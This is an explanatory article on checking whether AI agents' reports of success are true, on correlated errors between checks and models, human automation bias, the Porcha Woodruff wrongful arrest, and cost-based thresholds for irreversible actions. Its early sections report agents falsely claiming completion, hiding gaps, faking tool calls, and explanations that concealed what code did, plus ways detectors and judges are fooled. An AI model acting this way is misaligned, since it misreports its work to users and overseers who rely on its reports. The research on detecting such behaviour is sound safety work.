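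Confident wording misled the judges. A good judge should be equally suspicious of a failed attempt whether the agent admits the failure or claims success, but these judges found the admitted failure more suspicious in 70% to 82% of pairs. Three judges that Advani examined more closely scored attempts with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than attempts with admissions of failure.

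The wording of an agent's closing message explains at most part of the judges' errors. When Advani removed the message, the AUROC of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose only from 0.576 to 0.640. On AppWorld, where there were no closing messages, no judge scored above 0.54. Advani suggests that judges there mistook a long series of actions for a finished task.

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding reports with their records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This test used individual claims about code, so its result is not directly comparable with Advani's.

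The same model did better with more guidance. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra to check for the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports, such as test results that belong to a different version of the code. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, and they warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach the agents to evade it.

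Advani built a much simpler detector that counts words and pairs of words and takes about a millisecond per attempt. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, but only about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. If staff reviewed the 10% of attempts it rated most suspicious, they would catch 72% of false successes, and half of the attempts they reviewed would be false alarms.

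Advani reports that the best judge caught 13% of false successes at the same review rate, but this comparison appears unfair. Nearly half of the attempts in the judge's test were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of attempts could have caught only about 21% of the false successes. The AUROCs, 0.83 and 0.64, are a better comparison because they don't depend on the base rate. The simple detector is easy to fool. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed its verdict in 20% to 25% of cases.

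### Why do agents claim too much?

Training may reward agents for appearing to finish. Developers have agents attempt many tasks and reinforce the behavior that earns high grades. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to skipping ten files may get a lower grade than one that claims to have read them all.

Smyth and colleagues suggest both this explanation and another in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, training could not distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where the work is tedious but the claim is still easy to make.

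They tested neither explanation. The most direct evidence they cite is OpenAI's statement that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models claimed full coverage or hid the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the training did not carry over to long reviews, or rewards for apparent success are only part of the cause.

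Some evidence suggests that how much effort a task takes does not explain false claims of success. In AppWorld, 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks came with a claim of success, compared with 70.1% on the hardest, though these were older models. Guo, Liu and their co-workers found that strict output formats made concealment more common, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer leaves no room for "I could not open the file".

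An agent might also lose track of which files it has opened. Forgetting alone should sometimes lead it to understate its work, but OverclaimBench did not count understatements. A better test of the training explanation would train two copies of a model with graders that differ only in whether they have access to the log, and compare the copies' reports.

### What developers say about their latest models

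Developers publish system cards describing the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, says in its summary that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a developer instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low.

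In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Those flags cover other misaligned behaviour as well as false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" as one kind of misaligned behaviour.

How often an agent's success report is true depends heavily on the test. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, the same model falsely claimed full coverage or hid a gap in 40 of 100 reviews.

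*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative test of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Overall, the model seemed to overclaim about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, although at first it seemed to have almost stopped cheating. An automatic grader had flagged some of its solutions, but its explanations were so convincing that the flags looked like mistakes. On closer inspection, the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which hid what the solutions did.

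### Tying claims to records

Guo, Liu and their co-workers found that instructing agents to be honest reduced concealment only slightly. A service can instead ignore the agent's closing message and check the final state. After an agent reports a refund, the escrow service's software can search the payment ledger for a completed transfer of $40 to the right buyer. Checking a whole task this way is harder. Tau2-bench can do it because its designers specified the correct final database for every task, but nobody has specified the correct result of a real customer's request in advance. The service can still check specific claims, such as the amount and the recipient.

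A file review may leave no final state to check, so the evidence has to come from the log. A claim-to-evidence record lists each claim beside the log entry that supports it. For the pull request, this record would split "Done" into three claims.

| Claim | Log entry | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The two versions are merged | The merge succeeded | Yes |
| The merged code passes its tests | 225 tests passed | Yes, for those tests |
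| The pull request contains the merged code | An upload to the main project succeeded | No, because the pull request follows the contributor's copy |

Cases from Yang and colleagues show what such a record needs. One agent called a website "deployed and healthy" after a health check that had examined an older version, so each entry should name the version it applies to. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error, so a record should keep the full output. A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The agent should have reported that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. Even when an entry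 accurately records that tests passed, those tests might not catch a wrong patch.

The agent must not be able to write or edit the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident where agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reports with evidence lead people to make better decisions. They warn against scoring agents only on whether they avoid false claims, because an agent could then score well by reporting almost nothing. They suggest comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same work, and giving the accurate one the best score. If the refund is awaiting approval, the escrow agent should say that it has requested the refund but the money has not yet been sent.

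## Does a second check, by a machine or a person, make a verdict safer?

The escrow service's check accepts 5% of false delivery claims. Suppose the service adds a second check that also accepts 5% of them, and pays only when a claim passes both. If the two checks' errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of false claims pass both. If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, and the second accepts 60% of the false claims that the first let through, 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% pass both.

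| Arrangement | False claims that pass | Wrong payments among 2,000 false claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| One check | 5% | 100 |
| Two checks with unrelated mistakes | 0.25% | 5 |
| Two checks, where the new one repeats 60% of the old one's mistakes | 3% | 60 |
| The same check run twice, with no randomness | 5% | 100 |

An extra check also delays a larger number of honest sellers. If each check rejects 1% of true claims and those mistakes are unrelated too, 1.99% of true claims fail at least one check, which is 1,950 deliveries instead of 980. If the service instead paid when a claim passed either check, it would reject almost no true claims but accept 9.75% of false ones.

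### Conditional independence

Error rates multiply only if the checks are conditionally independent given the outcome. For false claims, this means:

P(both accept | claim is false) = P(old check accepts | claim is false) × P(new check accepts | claim is false)

Two good checks will agree about most claims because both are right, so the service has to look only at false claims to find out whether both checks let the same ones through.

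Two checks most obviously lose conditional independence when they share inputs. If both examine the courier's photo, both will wrongly pass a parcel that the courier photographs and then takes away, however different the two programs are. Shared training data have a similar effect. Two classifiers trained on records that count every undisputed order as delivered will both learn to predict disputes rather than deliveries. A reviewer who sees "verified" before looking at the photo may also be more likely to accept the photo than one who sees it alone.

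Checks with none of these connections can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 90% of false claims are crude and each check accepts 1% of those, while the other 10% are skilful and each check accepts 41%. Each check then accepts 5% of false claims overall. Even if the two checks err independently on any particular claim, both accept 16.8% of the skilful claims, and so about 1.7% of all false claims. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

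### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. If three versions each gave a wrong answer 5% of the time and failed independently, at least two would be wrong only 0.7% of the time.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. Each version was extremely reliable, but 1,255 of the inputs caused more than one version to fail, substantially more than independence would predict.

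*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to faults in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made different errors that caused failures on the same inputs, as in the example of the skilful fakes. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, even though the programmers worked separately.

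Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that the independence assumption failed for this particular program, which leaves open whether several versions are still better than one. In the escrow example, 3% is better than 5%, but it would be a mistake to plan for 0.25%, which assumes independence.

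When a system has to be extremely reliable, testing can't easily confirm that two programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion runs, and confirming that rate would take tens of billions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

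Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. Language models now write programs cheaply, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with many versions again. Whether the extra versions help depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

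*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

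Suppose a service asks two models each question and acts only if they agree. The first model is wrong on 100 questions, and the second is also wrong on 50 of those. If the second model picked its wrong answers at random, about 17 of the errors would get through. If the models give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, 30 get through. The check still catches most of the first model's errors, but fewer than it would if the second model's wrong answers were random.

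Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and design. Buying from two companies therefore gives less protection than it seems to, and the protection may shrink as models improve. Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. A grader that makes the same error as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as right, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. This problem is separate from the one described earlier, in which confident wording misled language-model judges.

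Newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.

Those figures are stronger evidence against voting than against using several models. All 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so a service that acted only on unanimous answers would act wrongly on at most 1.6%. It would have to leave undecided every question on which the models disagreed, and there could be a great many.

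*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one. The correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because some shared error comes from chance, which no additional forecaster could remove. For example, two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens.

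### Agents that check less in teams

A service can also use a team of AI agents in which one agent reviews another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if the program misses it. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

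In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, who could not contact one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models. Capability doesn't explain the pattern, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, in another task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

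Adding reviewers did not consistently bring the teams back to the behaviour of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, and in each case a coder could not finish until the reviewer approved. The finding held when they told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the system as a whole.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they found. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

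The two changes that helped most were putting a single coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The estimates below are for the sepsis task and combine all five models.

| Arrangement | Share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---:|
| Group chat | +12.5 points, not statistically significant |
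| Written safety requirements | +15.2 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | +31.8 points |
| One agent working alone | +24.1 points |

Catching more cases also meant treating more patients who did not have sepsis. The study covers only Claude models. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a "reviewed" label adds much when each reviewer sees only one part and nobody has to test the whole.

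### What an automated verdict does to a human reviewer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to overlook problems the system failed to flag or to follow wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms to rate, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

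The suggestions alone were right in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. Weighting the readers' results by the same proportions of right and wrong suggestions gives an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers did worse than the suggestions alone because they rejected some correct ones and accepted most of the wrong ones. The very experienced readers corrected many errors but introduced almost as many. The comparison doesn't show how either group would have done without suggestions.

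Reviewers in other experiments deferred to the AI far less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The 38 are 7% of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so the figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' failure rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also gave their own answer first. Among both the general public and people at the US Military Academy, 9% or fewer switched to wrong AI advice.

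Wrong advice may mislead a reviewer even when it doesn't come from a machine. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the participants less accurate under either label. This suggests that the reviewer's problem comes partly from seeing anyone's verdict too early.

The strength of automation bias also depends on who the reviewers are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies without it used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it. A reviewer who knows the work and faces consequences for approving a bad claim is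 a better check than one with no expertise or stake in the result.

Time pressure seems to matter too, though the evidence is limited. In the tumour-cell experiment, the experts gave in to wrong advice about equally often with and without time pressure, but when they gave in under pressure, their estimates appeared to be further from the truth.

### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

A case from Detroit shows that many people can approve the same mistake. In 2023, police were looking for a woman who had taken part in a carjacking. An investigator ran a face-recognition search on an image from a petrol station's camera, got 73 candidates and narrowed them to Porcha Woodruff. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked Woodruff's photo from a lineup. A police captain approved the request for an arrest warrant, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed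 it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

The victim, the captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate were all wrong. The face-recognition search and the victim were both responding to the same resemblance. Such a search selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick the person it found from a lineup even if she is innocent. The lineup looked like independent evidence because the victim had spent hours with the culprit. The captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate had no new observation of the culprit to add.

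When the officer in charge of the case, LaShauntia Oliver, saw Woodruff at the detention centre, she immediately realised that Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, could not be the woman in the footage. This check gave Oliver independent information, but she had no authority to act on it. She testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant, and she could not reach the prosecutor's office that day. She told the magistrate that police had arrested the wrong person, but the magistrate said that only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left on bond that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges against her stood for almost three more weeks.

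A human review is therefore useful only if the reviewer has time to look, sees evidence that the machine did not use, and can stop the action. An escrow employee meets these conditions if they call the buyer before seeing the classifier's verdict and can hold the payment. None of the conditions are met when an employee with a target of one claim every ten seconds looks at the same photo under a green "verified" label.

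### What courts and legislators require

Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. The court found that she had not shown that the warrant lacked probable cause. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the face-recognition search had tainted the lineup. The judge found this argument compelling but did not rule on it, because Woodruff's side declined to make it. Detroit's police have since begun requiring independent evidence beyond a face-recognition lead and a lineup before they seek a warrant.

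Another federal court went further in November 2026. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge, S. Chad Meredith, wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a report by Reuters. He let the suit against the detective continue and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling rests on Osorio's allegations, which no jury has tested.

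Neither ruling binds other courts, and together they leave open what counts as corroboration. If a lineup built around the match is enough, police can satisfy the rule with evidence that fails in the same way as the match.

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems find people at a distance by comparing them with a database. The rule does not cover biometric verification, such as a phone's face unlock. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

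The most valuable part of this rule is that the two people must check separately, which should stop one from simply endorsing the other's verdict. But the rule does not require them to use different evidence. Detroit's analyst and manager both confirmed the choice of Woodruff, and two more people comparing the same blurred image with the same photo might have done so too. The Act does require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output, and that the system's design help them stay aware of automation bias.

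The EU's Court of Justice has considered the related question of whether a score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A woman who was refused a loan because of her score asked the agency for information about it. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

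The court rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had only produced a number and the bank could say a person had made the decision.

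Under the ruling, what a reviewer does matters more than whether one is present. If a lender's staff can overrule a score but almost never do, the score may count legally as the decision. To show otherwise, a company needs records of how often its reviewers disagree with the system and what evidence they used.

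## How sure must a system be before it acts irreversibly?

The escrow service has been releasing money at a score of 0.9, a threshold that nobody has justified. Rudner argued that how much evidence people should demand depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the service can estimate the cost of its mistakes, it can calculate how much evidence it needs.

### Weighing two mistakes

Suppose that paying for a parcel that never arrived costs the service $500, because the transfer is final and the buyer gets a refund. Wrongly holding back a payment costs $2, because the seller has to wait a few days and complains. Call these losses L and B, and let p be the probability that the parcel arrived, given everything the service knows. Releasing the money costs (1 − p)L on average, and withholding it costs pB. Releasing is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than pB, which works out as

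p > L / (L + B)

Here the threshold is 500 / 502, or 99.6%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If "withhold" meant a final refund to the buyer, an honest seller would lose $500 as well, and the threshold would drop to 50%. The service has to be so sure before paying because it can lift a hold later but cannot take back a payment.

### Paying for a further check

The service can also buy more evidence. Suppose that for $1 an employee can call the buyer and find out for certain whether the parcel arrived.

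| Probability that the parcel arrived | Cost of releasing | Cost of withholding | Cost of checking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | $300.00 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| 99% | $5.00 | $1.98 | $1.00 |
| 99.9% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

Checking is cheaper than withholding when p is above 50%, and cheaper than releasing when p is below 99.8%. The call saves the most at 99.6%, where releasing and withholding each cost $1.99. A call that cost more than $1.99 would never be worth making.

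When 2% of claims are false, a "verified" verdict is right 99.90% of the time, as calculated earlier with Bayes' rule. Releasing the money on that verdict costs about 51 cents on average, so it is justified. When 20% of claims are false, the same verdict is right only 98.75% of the time. Releasing the money then costs $6.23 on average, so the employee should call.

A bank that sees only "verified" has to treat all these claims alike, but the service can use the scores. Sixty parcels were missing among the 3,980 claims that scored between 0.9 and 0.97. Calling the buyer for every claim in that range would cost $3,980 and prevent $30,000 in wrong payments. For claims that scored 0.99 or higher, releasing the money without a call costs an average of only 6 cents per claim.

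A similar rule applies to classifiers that can abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If every error carries a loss of 1 and abstaining carries a loss of c, which is less than 0.5, the classifier should answer only when the probability of its top option is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, a yes/no classifier outputs yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, outputs no when it is below 20%, and abstains in between. The escrow limits have the same form, 1 − c/L and c/B, but they are not symmetric because the two errors cost different amounts.

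Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule requires knowing only which side of each limit the probability is on. The escrow service therefore needs to distinguish 99.7% from 99.9%, but not 99.9% from 99.99%. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto's *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

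The same arithmetic could make language models guess less. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing and propose stating the penalty for errors in the test instructions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

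A model may not accurately follow a rule that sets a confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, with no stated threshold, Gemma 27B, a fairly small open model, answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model gave too little weight to its own confidence, so an extra percentage point of confidence made up for only 0.66 points of threshold. It is safer to put the threshold in the software that acts on the answer than to rely on the model to apply it.

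### Treating, testing or doing neither

Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. The treatment threshold has the same form as the escrow threshold, with L as the harm of treating a healthy patient and B as the benefit of treating a sick one. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added two limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the disease is improbable enough, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and if it is probable enough, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is useful only between these limits, which depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

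*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) applies this to an infection that kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. Suppose treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 2%, and a negative test has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If a patient's probability of disease is 30%, a negative test lowers it to about 4%. That is still above 2%, so the doctor should start treatment whatever the test shows. The same is true for any patient whose probability before the test is above about 17%. The test may still be worth doing for other reasons, such as detecting drug resistance.

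Many tests give a graded result instead of a yes or no, so doctors can adjust the cut-off to how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing.

### Matching the evidence to the action

A check is worth doing only if its result could change what happens next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies this principle to AI agents that rely on stored facts. In the paper's example, an agent has a customer's address from 60 days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can send routine printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though the evidence about the address is the same in both cases.

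Wang and colleagues also prove that a larger potential loss doesn't always justify more checking. Suppose the escrow employee's call gives the right answer only 95% of the time, there is a 99% chance the parcel has arrived, and B is still $2.

| Loss from a wrong payment | Release | Withhold | Call and follow the answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 | $0.50 | $1.98 | $1.12 |
| $500 | $5.00 | $1.98 | $1.35 |
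| $5,000 | $50.00 | $1.98 | $3.60 |

Even after a reassuring call, there is a 1 in 1,882 chance that the parcel is missing. On a $5,000 payment, that is an expected loss of $2.66, more than the $2 cost of withholding, so the service should hold the money without calling, or find a better check. In practice B also rises with the price of the goods, so checking would be worthwhile for larger payments than this table suggests.

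Wang and colleagues built a program, AMV-Guard, that examines each action an agent proposes. It lists the facts the action depends on, estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, and chooses checks by how much they would improve the decision. In one experiment, the researchers kept the evidence the same and changed the size of the loss. The program checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It let through no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let through harmful actions in 64.2% of them.

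In the main test, which used simulated tasks from the ToolSandbox collection, AMV-Guard again let no harmful actions through and spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed rule with the same information. This result leaves out cases where the agent had misunderstood the request. With those included, about 7% of attempts did harm, because checking an address doesn't help if the agent is sending the wrong thing. AMV-Guard also approved an action in only 44% of cases.

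The results were weaker in AppWorld, where the researchers could transfer only part of the method. Harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 8.4% under the fixed rule, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. The experiments therefore support the principle of requiring more evidence when the possible loss is larger more strongly than this particular program. Someone also has to specify the size of each loss, and the simulations left out reputational damage and delayed effects.

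### The value of waiting

Sometimes more evidence will arrive without a check, and the only drawback is the delay. Economists studied this in decisions about land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry showed that a project can be worth postponing even when its expected benefits exceed its costs.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a valley now. Developing it would yield $60 million this decade and $60 million in the next. Preserving it would yield $40 million this decade. In the next decade, the preserved valley has a 40% chance of being worth $140 million, perhaps because a plant there yields a drug, and a 60% chance of being worth $10 million. The government will know which by the end of this decade.

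| Plan | Expected value in millions |
|---|---:|
| Develop now | 60 + 60 = $120 |
| Preserve for good | 40 + (0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 10) = $102 |
| Wait, then choose | 40 + (0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 60) = $132 |

Waiting, the third plan, is better because the government can still develop the valley later if it turns out to be worth little, while developing now would rule out preservation. If the government learned nothing by waiting, this plan would also be worth only $102 million. The extra $30 million is the quasi-option value, the value of what one learns by postponing an irreversible choice. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows how to use it in a decision. In this example, the government should wait because the $30 million gained by learning is more than the $18 million by which developing now beats preserving for good. Someone who compares only the first two plans would leave out the gain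 from learning and develop the valley.

The OECD's cost-benefit analysis chapter *Quasi-option value* points out that delay has no such value if no new information will emerge. Bernanke's (1980) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* similarly states that a firm should invest irreversibly only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

Economists disagree about how far the result extends to choices of degree, such as how much of the valley to develop. Earlier work found many exceptions, but in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. The size of the effect may matter more than its scope. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited in the OECD chapter, the quasi-option value was much less important than valuing the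 forests properly. A payment service may likewise gain more from a good estimate of L than from a refined theory of delay.

Delay can also be the irreversible choice. Boyles and colleagues cite a study of adults with HIV and suspected tuberculous meningitis, in which doctors' treatment threshold was 51.4% for a very stable patient but fell to 0% for a very unstable one, who might die while they waited. The OECD chapter describes irreversible effects on both sides of climate policy, since governments cannot recover money spent on controls and may be unable to reverse warming that occurs while they wait. Anyone who sets a program to hold every doubtful payment is assuming that holding is harmless, but if a seller needs the money this week to stay in business, B is far more than $2.

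### When the probability itself is wrong

The calculations so far take p as given. A safety report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A)

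Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

The escrow service has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a claim has a calibrated score of 99.99%, but there is a 1% chance that the photo is a new kind of forgery that nobody has tested the classifier on, and half of all claims in that situation are false. The probability that the parcel is missing is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.51%. That leaves a 99.49% chance that it arrived, which is below the threshold of 99.6%. Even a score of 100% would raise this only to 99.5%, which is still too low. The service needs evidence that would still be good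 if the classifier failed, such as a call to the buyer.

Ord and colleagues show that flawed arguments are common enough to matter. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One analysis put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

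The safety case for the New York collider had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the machine had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held even though the argument for it was faulty.

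Ord and colleagues argue that an unknown error is more likely to make a risk larger than smaller when the stated risk is close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. But the formula's result depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed, which nobody knows. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny figure is untrustworthy than for replacing it. A physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

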